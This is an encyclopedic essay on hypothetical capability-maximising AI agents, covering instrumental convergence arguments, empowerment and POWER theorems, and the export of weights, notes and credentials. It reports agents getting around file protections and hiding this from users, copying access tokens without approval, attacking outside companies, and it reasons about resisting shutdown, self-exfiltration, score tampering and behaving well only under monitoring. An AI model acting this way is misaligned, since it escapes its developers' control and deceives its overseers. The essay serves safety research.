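# AI agents that maximise capability, treat safety rules as obstacles and export what they learn

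## What a capability-maximising agent is and what it could export

A capability-maximising agent is a hypothetical AI agent whose objective is to increase what it can do. It gives safety rules no value of their own, and it tries to move what it has gained (its software, skills, notes and access to other systems) to places its developer does not control or did not authorise. No known system fits this description, and no single paper introduced the concept, which combines three ideas. The agent's pursuit of capability comes from an old argument about what almost any goal-directed machine would find useful. The idea that it would export what it gains comes from security analyses of AI systems that copy themselves off a developer's computers. Its disregard for safety rules has become clearer more recently, through experiments and incidents.

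An agent can have one of these features without the others, so observing one does not show that the rest are present. A system that a company uses to improve its successor has capability as its objective but may still follow every rule. Another agent may ignore rules just to finish a task, without trying to become more capable. An agent may also copy a password to an outside computer only to restart a stalled program.

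A system can also be capable without seeking more capability. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Cal Newport points out that Tesla's self-driving software has never started ignoring traffic laws to pursue its own goals, and that nobody expects AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting how proteins fold, to start working on other biological structures without being told to. These examples are fair evidence that ability alone does not give a system goals of its own. They are less relevant to the systems discussed here, which take open-ended instructions and choose their own intermediate steps.

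### Language-model agents and how training rewards them

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. An agent is a language model running in a loop. As OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes it, the model calls a tool (such as a program that fetches web pages or runs code), the result is added to the conversation as a new message, and the model runs again on the longer conversation, until it hands control back. Some models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI shows users at most a summary of it, partly because it may contain material that breaks the company's policies. Developers often run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that they intend it to stay in.

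Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that matters most here. The model attempts tasks many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The score need not reflect how the model earned it. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, such as by altering the tests its code should pass.

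*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* points out that models explore a range of strategies during training and learn to circumvent obstacles to their objectives. A missing file, a faulty library and a safety rule can all stand between a model and its reward during training. Whether the model learns to treat the rule differently from the faulty library depends a good deal on whether training ever scored the two differently.

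Reward shapes a model during training, though, and the trained model need not have reward, or whatever the reward measured, as its goal. A developer could train an agent only on capability scores and get one that pursues something else. The definition above concerns what the finished agent pursues. Saying that an agent "wants" or "values" an outcome means that its choices favour that outcome, and implies nothing about feelings.

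### Capability as an end and as a means

Philosophers distinguish a final goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake, from an instrumental goal, which it pursues because it helps with something else. Saving money is a final goal for a miser but an instrumental goal for someone who wants to buy a house. Their bank statements may look identical for years, until the house-buyer spends the savings.

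The same goes for an agent that gains access to a server it was not supposed to reach. If the agent wanted access only to finish a task, it has no reason to keep it once the task is done, or to seek it at all when an easier route exists. If its final goal was capability, it will never have enough. The logs at the moment of entry could be the same in both cases. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. If that is right, the two cases may differ less than they seem to.

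Most of the real evidence concerns capability as a means to some other goal. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the system had not run amok: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* quotes an expert who likewise separated capability from intent, and who blamed people for measuring success by an objective, relaxing the usual controls and underestimating the models. That seems right about motive, but it is less reassuring about consequences, since the agents still got out and attacked a company, even if they did so to pass a test.

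OpenAI uses "misaligned goals" for a category of risk that includes simple misunderstanding. Its example is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user asks it to clean up the desktop. That assistant pursued the wrong objective during one task, whereas a capability-maximising agent would keep its objective from task to task.

### Three ways a rule can enter a choice

An agent that could gain something by breaking a rule may value the rule, consider only actions the rule allows, or weigh the drawbacks of breaking it against the gain.

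An agent that values a rule, or what the rule protects, counts a breach as bad in itself. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wants Claude to value safety in this way. In the document that sets out how it wants Claude to behave, it asks Claude to place "terminal value" on broad safety, which means treating it as a final goal. Broad safety chiefly means not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Anthropic explains its reasons at length, but it does not want Claude's safety to depend on Claude accepting them.

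A limit removes options before any comparison starts. The same document contains a short list of hard constraints, including never giving serious help to people who seek weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic describes these as "boundaries or filters on the space of acceptable actions", and a persuasive argument for crossing one should only make Claude more suspicious. Unlike a value, a limit restricts what Claude does without giving it a mission to promote the outcome behind the rule. Anthropic accepts the awkward result that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight even to prevent somebody else's bioweapons attack. An agent that merely valued both oversight and preventing attacks might undermine oversight to stop the attack. The advantage of limits of this kind is that they can never conflict with one another, because refusing to act satisfies all of them.

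A capability-maximising agent also weighs the consequences of breaking a rule. Weighing is not sinister in itself, and Anthropic leaves most of Claude's decisions to a weighing of benefits and drawbacks. But this agent counts a breach as a drawback only if it leads to lost access, closer monitoring, retraining or shutdown. Treating a rule as an obstacle means considering only these consequences and giving the rule no moral weight.

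Suppose an agent would gain capability G by breaking a rule and lose capability L if somebody noticed, which has probability p. An agent that treats the rule as an obstacle breaks it whenever G is greater than p × L. If G is 10, L is 100 and the chance of detection is one in five, the expected loss is 20 and the agent complies. If the chance of detection falls to one in twenty, the expected loss falls to 5 and the agent breaks the rule. An agent that also places a value V on the rule itself breaks it only when G is greater than p × L + V. If V is 30, this agent complies in both cases, though it would break the rule for a gain of 40 under the weaker monitoring. An agent that holds the rule as a limit complies however large G is.

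All three kinds of agent comply when closely watched, so good behaviour then is poor evidence of which kind one has. Their behaviour diverges when monitoring weakens or the potential gain grows. The calculation also explains why a developer might want both values and limits, because a large enough gain can outweigh a value and a limit covers only the cases someone anticipated.

Reinforcement learning also distinguishes between penalising unsafe behaviour and constraining it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a penalty rarely guarantees safety. A drone that loses 100 points for a collision may still choose to collide because it expects more reward elsewhere, because the designers set the penalty on the wrong scale, or because its estimates are wrong in unfamiliar situations. The alternative is a constrained Markov decision process, in which designers record reward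 and safety costs separately. Training then seeks the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected reward E[R] among those whose expected costs satisfy E[Cᵢ] ≤ dᵢ, where dᵢ is the limit on the i-th kind of cost. Higher reward does not raise these limits. The guarantee is still imperfect, because a limit on the average cost allows occasional breaches and training only approximates the solution.

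An everyday example is a coding agent that needs to change a file and finds that it is read-only. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, staged this situation with 100 real coding sessions. They cut each session partway through and had a second AI model play the user and the computer from there on. They tested GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, and each got round the protection, or tried to, in between 87 and 94 of its 100 runs. In one run, Terra's first attempt to unlock the file was blocked. It correctly identified a second protection and removed that too, presenting each step as a routine repair, then carried on for some sixty messages without mentioning it to the user.

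That result alone is ambiguous, because a read-only file may be a mistake that a helpful colleague would fix. So Lim and Neo ran the same 100 sessions again with a written project rule against editing such files or changing their permissions. Terra and DeepSeek stopped entirely. Kimi K3 still set off the detector in 13 runs. In one, it acknowledged the rule as a hard constraint but treated it as an obstacle, reasoning, "I need to work around it." In another, it began to unlock the file, reread the rule, left the file alone and put the change in a different file, which followed the wording of the rule but possibly not its purpose.

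This behaviour does not make Kimi K3 a capability-maximising agent. Lim and Neo call it overeagerness, where a model oversteps while trying to achieve the user's goal, and distinguish it from scheming, where a model works towards a goal of its own. Here the agent was trying to get the file changed because the user wanted it changed. One written sentence was also enough to stop the behaviour in two of the three models.

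### What the agent could export

Capability export means moving weights, skills, notes, tools or access to a place the developer does not control or did not authorise. Authorisation is the important part because coding agents routinely send code to outside servers, mostly at the user's request.

The table lists the exports from largest to smallest. The sizes are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the first assumes a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each.

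| What moves | Rough size | What it takes to use it elsewhere | Whether the developer can undo the export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A terabyte | Specialised chips and software to run the model | No, once someone else holds a copy |
| Abilities passed on by distillation | Megabytes to many gigabytes of text | Another model, and the computing power to train it | No, the abilities now sit in the other model |
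| Tools and code | Kilobytes to megabytes | An agent or person able to run them | In part, by fixing the weakness a tool relies on |
| Written notes | Kilobytes | An agent or person able to read and apply them | Only by changing the facts they describe |
| Credentials (passwords, access tokens) | Under a kilobyte | A system that still accepts them | Yes, by cancelling them |

Of the things an agent could export, only its weights contain the whole model. Self-exfiltration is when a model copies its own weights to a computer its developer does not control, and self-replication is when it sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, transfers some of the abilities without copying the weights. How much transfers depends on the receiving model and the outputs.

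The smaller items deserve more attention than their size suggests. An agent built on a language model does not usually change its weights while it works, so what it learns during a task (which approach succeeded, where a system is weak) survives the session only in saved text and code. For such agents, "exporting what they learn" therefore mostly means exporting notes and tools. A page of notes leaving a data centre is also much harder to notice than a terabyte, and a credential a few dozen characters long may give access to the store where the weights are kept.

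A mild real example of capability export involves credentials. Lim and Neo cite OpenAI's report that its model GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job, when the user had asked only to keep the job alive. This counts as capability export because the model moved access somewhere nobody had approved, though it did so to finish the user's work. In Lim and Neo's own test, the agent's credential failed while a colleague's valid one was in a nearby file. The three models used the colleague's credential in between 1 and 6 runs out of 100. Their inclination to use it may be higher than these rates, because in some runs the agent never found it.

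Anthropic asks Claude to do the opposite of nearly everything in the definition. Claude should avoid acquiring capabilities beyond what the current task needs, and should not undermine legitimate oversight or try to self-exfiltrate. These are aims, and Anthropic concedes in the same document that training may leave a model with flawed values that neither the company nor the model has noticed.

### Breaking in, breaking out, escape and infiltration

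News coverage in 2026 used "rogue AI" for several quite different events. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Oliver Sourbut, October 2026) separates four types. Breaking in is gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, by technical means or trickery, as human criminals have done for decades. Breaking out is leaving the environment meant to contain the agent. The other two are full escape and insider infiltration. Judging by their names, full escape means the agent keeps running where its developer cannot reach it, and insider infiltration means it stays inside an organisation and abuses a trusted position there.

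Sourbut judges that breaking in and breaking out have already happened, and he uses the Hugging Face attack as his running example. He describes full escape and insider infiltration as still hypothetical, though "perhaps nearby".

His four types classify what agents do, and he deliberately leaves aside why AI systems go rogue. An agent with an ordinary task and a poor grasp of its limits could do any of the four. The types also differ in how much they involve export. An agent can break into a system, or out of a sandbox, and take nothing away. Insider infiltration need not move anything either, since the agent is already where the valuable things are. Full escape is the type that depends on export. In its most complete form, the agent has to export its weights, the largest item in the table, because an agent that leaves them behind still runs on its developer's machines, and the developer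 can switch it off.

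## The argument that such an agent would seek power and survival

*The Basic AI Drives* (2007), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, argues that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design, whatever their purpose, to try to improve themselves, protect themselves and gather resources "unless explicitly counteracted". He called these tendencies "drives". In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its present name, instrumental convergence. Both men reason from what would help an agent reach its goal, not from observations of real systems, so the argument depends on their premises about how an agent chooses.

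### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro's favourite example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he works out what this robot would have reason to do. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people unplugging it, and even to kill a roboticist who keeps trying. More computing power would improve its play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so it also has reasons to break into computers and rob banks. The robot has no malice, but its goal gives no negative weight to murder or theft, so only the prospect of winning fewer games can deter it.

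The argument included export from the start. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro predicted that the robot would try to break into other machines and copy itself. In his 2013 article, he explains that damage usually happens in one place, so a system is safer if it spreads its data and copies over several places, or builds other agents that pursue the same goal.

He expected barriers to fail too. If developers wall a system off from its own code, it will treat the wall as another of its "problems to solve". If they give it a revulsion against changing itself, it may build a second agent to make the changes. His premises show that the system has a reason to get round the barrier, but not that it will succeed, which depends on how good the barrier is.

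Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argues that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to prevent anyone from turning it off, because it would then play none. The argument is hard to fault, but it applies only to systems that have such a goal and can see what threatens it. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, took Omohundro to be describing the kinds of AI that already existed, and dismissed the idea. The post is right about ordinary chess programs, which search through positions on a board, none of which represents the power cable. Omohundro's robot can also predict how events outside the game affect the number of games it wins. Language-model agents are closer to the robot in this respect, because they can read and reason about servers, passwords and shutdown commands.

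Omohundro's argument also requires the robot to pursue its goal consistently, and he argues that outside pressure will make it do so. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will spend money travelling in circles. Competitors exploit such inconsistencies, so markets and evolution tend to remove them. A system that can rewrite itself would also remove the ones nobody has exploited yet. The result is an agent that maximises expected utility, meaning that it scores every possible outcome and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average score.

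This pressure may be weaker than he thinks. Bostrom points out that an agent loses little by holding some incoherent beliefs if it doesn't expect to meet a cunning bookmaker. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes that agents maximise expected utility in order to defend a version of the convergence thesis, but he doubts that optimisation forces agents to become expected-utility maximisers.

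### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a brilliant planner could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach. If he is right, great ability would not by itself make an agent care about safety rules, and a capability-maximising agent is at least logically possible. Bostrom notes that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. By the same reasoning, intelligence combined with a desire for capability should be unusually stable. But the thesis concerns only what is possible, not how often training would produce a capability-maximising agent. Bostrom adds that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent whatever goal one likes would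 be easy in practice.

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these would raise their chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. Bostrom discusses survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He is more guarded than Omohundro and gives exceptions to most of these. He also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He observes that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

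### What changes when capability is already the goal

Bostrom argues that for most agents, greater intelligence is worth having only as far as it helps them achieve their goals. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. He cites the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. A capability-maximising agent would never have enough ability, because it wants ability for its own sake. We can therefore predict that it will seek more without relying on a convergence argument. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an AI resembling a language model might want to become larger or smarter as a final goal.

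What such an agent would seek depends largely on exactly how its goal is defined. Omohundro points out that a chess robot whose goal is to maximise its internal count of wins can raise the count without playing. Similarly, if training leaves an agent wanting high capability scores, the agent might score higher by altering the scoring program than by learning. It would then want real ability only to tamper with the scores and keep anyone from correcting them.

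Keeping its goals unchanged matters less to a capability-maximising agent than to most agents. The chess robot would resist a change that made it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom considers keeping the same goals even more fundamental than survival for software that can copy itself, since any copy with the same goal can carry on the work. But suppose a developer offers the capability-maximising agent an upgrade that doubles its abilities and also teaches it to value safety rules. The agent would soon be more capable, but it would later pass up gains that required breaking a rule. It should accept if it cares mostly about the near future, and refuse if it looks further ahead and expects those lost gains to exceed the benefit of the upgrade.

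Other kinds of agents might sometimes accept a change of goal too. Bostrom suggests that an agent could adopt honouring its commitments as a final goal so that others will trust it, and Omohundro imagines criminal systems agreeing to value the law to avoid prison.

The prediction that the agent would seek survival still depends on the convergence argument, because survival is not part of the definition of capability. Bostrom's version requires that the agent's goal extend some way into the future and that the agent could still help achieve it later. An agent that wants ever more ability always has a reason to keep existing, even though an agent that wants only to finish tonight's task has little reason to exist tomorrow. If a copy counts as the same agent, the agent is safest with several copies in different places. Self-exfiltration is then a form of self-preservation. *If Anyone Builds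 It* describes an AI that "urgently wants to be somewhere else" when its developer is about to retrain it or shut it down, which is when the agent has most reason to attempt self-exfiltration.

Whether the agent has a reason to export anything less than its weights depends on whose capability it wants. If it wants only itself and its copies to be capable, sending its notes to an unrelated model helps it only if that model will help it later. If it wants capability to exist anywhere at all, distilling its skills into another model achieves the goal directly, and its own survival matters much less. It would still have some reason to survive, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the other model's, a point Omohundro makes about copied systems in general.

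It is easier to see why such an agent would seek resources. Becoming more capable takes chips, electricity and money, even if the agent has no interest in physical things. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares such an AI to people who eat with plastic spoons and depend on the chemical plants that make the plastic, though they don't care about the plants themselves. Bostrom argues that even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips might gather resources without limit if doing so had no downside, since it could always use more of them to check that it really had made 32. An agent that maximises capability would keep seeking resources even without this endless checking, because capability has no obvious upper limit.

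Wanting more resources need not lead to conflict, however. Bostrom accepts that acquiring more may not be worthwhile when the agent has no easy way to do it or faces rivals as powerful as itself. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI with a plausible but uncertain chance of threatening humanity would also have less motive to fight. He thinks the most important factor is how much the AI expects to gain from cooperation. This reasoning suggests that a capability-maximising agent may gain ability fastest by obeying its developer, as long as the developer keeps buying it more chips.

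### From useful to pursued to catastrophic

Bostrom's wording of the thesis runs together what would help an agent and what the agent will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates them and adds a stronger claim that arguments for catastrophe need. He calls the three claims Goal Realization, Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
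- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad finds that many writers define convergence as Goal Realization and then assume or argue that Goal Pursuit follows. His main target, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that AI could take power from humanity, depends on all three claims.

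Thorstad illustrates the first gap with a bank robbery. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Whether he would rob a bank depends on what else he cares about, not only on how useful money is. The second gap concerns degree. Most people, Thorstad included, seek some money, but few would rob a bank, and fewer still want to rule the world. An agent that collects some extra computing power has therefore given little evidence about how much harm it would do to get more.

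If an agent has no competing values, the first gap almost closes. Thorstad supposes that he would get away with robbing the bank, so only his concern for other people, fairness and the law stops him. A capability-maximising agent has no such concerns, so it will take a useful opportunity that it notices, provided that it expects to gain more than it would from the alternatives.

The second gap closes only in part. Thorstad describes two forms of misalignment that might be severe enough to cause catastrophe. An agent might give human disempowerment far too little negative weight, or it might give it a reasonable weight but value something else so much that enough of it would outweigh the harm. A capability-maximising agent is misaligned in the first way by definition, so none of its values would make it stop. But it would disempower people only if it expected to gain more capability that way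 than by working with them. That depends on its opportunities and its chances of success, which assumptions about its values cannot establish.

Defining the agent this way also narrows the conclusion. Thorstad's claims concern a wide range of intelligent agents, whereas this is a single, deliberately extreme one. The conclusion is only that such an agent, if somebody built it, would seek power whenever power helped it achieve its goals. Whether training would ever produce one is a separate question, to which Thorstad's scepticism still fully applies.

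### Misspecified rewards and a chatbot's answers

Those who expect badly misaligned agents usually argue that developers cannot write down exactly what they want, so they reward something easier to measure. Thorstad's main example, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is a superintelligent system asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person tumours so that it can run medical trials. The real cases are much smaller. Researchers rewarded one agent for seeing as few dry tomato plants as possible, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a sensible reward. In places where keys were plentiful, one agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected the keys and ignored the chests.

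A capability score is one such easily measured stand-in. It rises with ability but leaves out nearly everything else a developer cares about.

Thorstad accepts that rewards could go dramatically wrong if developers had to hard-code simple goals into a system. But he sees no reason to assume that an advanced system would receive its goals that way, since language models already understand a good deal about morality and about what people mean. To illustrate this, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours, it refused and said it would aim to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. He adds that no known case of an agent learning the wrong goal is nearly as severe as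 the catastrophic claim requires.

The answers are decent evidence that the model understands the request, which makes Russell's story less convincing as a story about misunderstanding, but they are much weaker evidence about which goals would guide the model's actions. A capability-maximising agent would also reject inducing tumours if it expected a frank answer to get it retrained. Thorstad comes close to saying this when he remarks that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would hardly serve its goals by announcing its plans. His other example is even less informative. When asked about collecting keys and leaving the chests shut, GPT-4o objected that this would be a poor strategy because the game gives points for opened chests, but an agent that cared only about points would have objected too.

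Models already sometimes act against what they say. In Lim and Neo's test, Kimi K3 tried to get round a rule it had just acknowledged. In a UK government test in July 2026, a Claude model attacked a real software project, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. But the rule in Lim and Neo's test did stop the other two models, which gives Thorstad some support. Understanding a rule evidently affects what a model does, but does not ensure that the model will follow it.

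Convergence can also support a weaker argument for concern. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers who doubt that alignment will keep humanity safe, treat it as one of several difficulties, alongside conflicts between human and AI goals and the uninspiring record of alignment techniques so far. Thorstad's criticism defeats the attempt to derive catastrophe from convergence alone, but not this argument, which requires only that convergence make alignment less likely to succeed. However, the weaker argument doesn't yield a definite prediction. Tarsney likewise finds "at least an element of truth" in the thesis but thinks it may predict little about behaviour, except for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

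### Whether the danger lies in the plans or in the agent

Some writers locate the danger in the plans for achieving hard goals, rather than in an AI's values. Rob Bensinger argued in 2023 that if one picked a plan at random from all those that would achieve some enormously hard feat, such as running a copy of a human mind on a computer, with shorter plans more likely to be picked, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. If so, it would hardly matter what the AI valued.

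Alexander Turner, who wrote his doctorate on the origins of instrumental convergence, rejects this reasoning in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026). He thinks it confuses two claims. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals an AI could have would give it reasons for similar actions, such as seeking power. What he calls success-conditioned convergence is the claim that most plans that achieve a hard goal involve dangerous behaviour. Both claims depend on what he calls AI psychology, meaning anything that affects how the system computes its next action. Even treating shorter plans as more likely assumes something about which plans an AI would think of and select.

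Turner makes the hidden assumption explicit. People who see the danger in the task itself are picturing an AI that chooses by this rule:

f(Plans) = the plan p in Plans with the highest SuccessProbability(p)

An AI with a sound safety constraint would choose the plan most likely to succeed from among the safe ones, and would succeed less often. Turner calls the difference the alignment tax. If the best plan overall has a 90% chance of success and the best safe plan has 70%, the tax is 20 percentage points. The AI's psychology determines whether it accepts the lower chance of success, but the size of the tax depends on the world.

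A capability-maximising agent is Turner's pure success-maximiser, with capability as the measure of success. It chooses whichever plan is better by that measure, safe or dangerous. If the best dangerous plan beats the best safe one by a single percentage point, the agent takes it, whatever the harm to others. Because the agent's psychology is part of its definition, Turner's objection does not block the step from its goal to its choices. The objection applies to the further claim that real AI systems choose like this. He does not rule that out, and he accepts as a reasonable conjecture that optimising hard for success would by default produce systems that select dangerous plans.

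The best reply to Turner came from a reader who commented beneath the essay and compared plans to the particles of a gas. Two equal containers are connected by an open sliding door. Anyone who shuts the door will fail to trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, basically because very few arrangements of the particles are so uneven. This is still a good explanation even though a machine that tracked every particle and moved the door fast enough could in principle beat the odds. Similarly, if most programs capable of uploading a mind would also kill everyone, that might largely explain why a particular AI killed everyone, even if a safer AI was possible. The commenter leaves open whether AI resembles the gas. Turner answered that the fault would still lie in how people generate the programs and could not lie in the set of programs itself.

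The comparison works for the gas because nothing sorts the particles as the door closes, but training sorts plans by strengthening some ways of choosing and weakening others. When developers also reward a model for following rules, they make safe plans more likely, so the odds for a random plan are a poor guide to what the model will do. Training on capability scores alone doesn't favour safe plans, so the comparison fits that case better. It is still inexact, because a language model has learned from human writing before this training starts, and the plans it produces are far from a random sample.

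## What the formal theorems prove

To prove anything about an agent that maximises capability, researchers must first decide how to measure capability. Some have chosen a measure and asked what an agent that maximised it would do. Others have assumed almost nothing about an agent's goal and asked how often it would still seek power.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted one quantity that could guide any animal or robot, so that designers would not have to invent a new goal for each. They noticed that sugar matters to a bacterium, rank to a chimpanzee and money to a person for a similar reason: having more of it opens up more options. Their measure, empowerment, is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can pass into what the agent later senses:

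Empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is a sequence of actions, and S is what the agent's sensors read afterwards. Their mutual information, I(A; S), is the average number of bits that the reading reveals about the actions. Empowerment is the maximum of I(A; S) over every way of choosing the actions at random. If the sensors would read the same whatever the agent did, its empowerment is zero. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment – an Introduction* that the random mixture of actions that attains the maximum is used only to measure what the agent could do, and that an empowerment-seeking agent does not behave that way.

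In a world without randomness, an agent that can reach N states has an empowerment of log₂ N. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) gives this form for the noiseless case. The agent's actions determine what its sensors read, so the reading can reveal at most which reachable state the agent picked, and it reveals most when every state is equally likely. Suppose an agent can reach eight states and its developer wants to keep it out of four of them.

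| Situation | States the agent can reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the way | 8 | 3 bits |
| A working barrier around four states | 4 | 2 bits |
| A written rule against entering the four, which nobody enforces | 8 | 3 bits |
| The same rule, with certain shutdown after any breach | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| The agent is already shut down | 1 | 0 bits |

The barrier reduces the agent's empowerment by one bit, so an agent that maximised empowerment would have a reason to remove it. The unenforced rule doesn't reduce empowerment, because the agent can still reach the four forbidden states. If breaking the rule leads to certain shutdown, the agent can reach five states: the four permitted ones and the off state. The rule therefore affects empowerment only through its enforcement, and an agent that maximised empowerment would give the rule itself no weight.

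Klyubin and colleagues describe two ways an agent can gain empowerment. It can move to places where its actions have more effect, or it can change its own sensors and actuators. These correspond fairly well to gaining access and to self-improvement. Their example of self-improvement is an animal that lives in total darkness. If keeping eyes uses resources, an animal that maximises empowerment will lose them. If it can also produce a flash that it sees, it will keep both the eyes and the flash whether or not the flash is useful, which makes this a simple example of capability as a final goal.

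*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) simulates an agent in a small grid world, parts of which are closed to anyone without a key. The agent starts at the bottom of a hallway, and the key lies at the top. It has no task that needs the key and is rewarded only for being in states with high empowerment. It fetches the key and then walks to the middle of the room, from where it has the largest choice of distinct things to do.

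Ji and colleagues prove a limited version of the claim that an empowered agent is also capable in the ordinary sense of being good at whatever task comes along. They suppose that an agent has learned a set of skills and then finds out which states are rewarded, where the rewards are random and favour no state in advance. If the world has finitely many states, the expected reward from the agent's best skill is at least a fixed fraction (about half, on their scale) of the information its skills carry.

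The guarantee fails outside those conditions. An agent that can set a dial to a million slightly different positions has almost 20 bits of empowerment but hardly any useful ability. Ji and colleagues prove that in a continuous world, an agent's skills can be arbitrarily numerous and distinguishable, yet lead to places so close together that any smooth reward gives them similar values. Even in a world with finitely many states, high empowerment may be nearly useless if the rewards depend on things the agent can't control. A developer who trains an agent on task scores is therefore rewarding something different from empowerment, and the two might produce quite different behaviour.

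### Knowledge-seeking agents

Knowledge is another thing a capability-maximising agent might want. Laurent Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) defines an agent whose only goal is to find out how its world works. The agent starts with a probability for every computable world it might be in, and prefers actions whose results will rule out as much of that probability as possible. Orseau proved that, for certain ways of weighing the future, the agent's exploration becomes optimal in the long run, whereas AIXI, the standard mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent, can settle into suboptimal behaviour.

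In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave several idealised agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. The reward-maximising agent uses the box to feed itself the highest possible reward. After that it only has to keep its code intact, so under reasonable assumptions it behaves exactly like an agent whose sole task is to survive. The knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box alone, because it learns nothing about the world from inputs it wrote itself.

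This is a formal counterpart to the worry that an agent trained on capability scores might tamper with the scores instead of learning. An agent that wanted only knowledge would have no use for a faked score, but it would also have no reason to spare whatever it experimented on. These agents need unlimited computation, so nobody can build one, and real systems may or may not approach the ideal that the results describe.

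### The POWER theorem

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask what one can expect agents to do without knowing their goals. They model the world as a finite Markov decision process. In this model, the world is always in one of finitely many states, the agent can see which one, and each action leads to new states with fixed probabilities. A reward function R assigns a number to every state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient. The optimal value V* is the largest discounted total of reward that any policy could achieve.

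They define the POWER of a state s (in capitals, to distinguish it from the everyday word) as:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the total finite for very patient agents. A state has high POWER if an agent starting there could do well under many different reward functions. Turner and colleagues prefer this to empowerment partly because the usual form of empowerment measures control only at a single moment some number of steps ahead, not over what happens before then.

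Suppose a very patient agent can choose among four end states, one of which is shutdown, and will stay for ever in the one it reaches. Suppose also that the reward of each end state is drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each state is equally likely to be the best, so the probability that the best is not shutdown is 3/4. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the expected best of k draws is k/(k + 1), so the agent's POWER is 4/5 while it can still reach all four end states and 1/2 once it has shut down.

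The theorem relies on symmetry, so it does not need independent rewards. If a reward function gives 3 to shutdown and 2, 1 and 0 to the other end states, an optimal agent shuts down. But there are 24 ways to arrange the four rewards, and the agent shuts down only in the 6 that give shutdown the 3. "Most" in the theorem refers to this kind of count. For any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one, provided that the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller.

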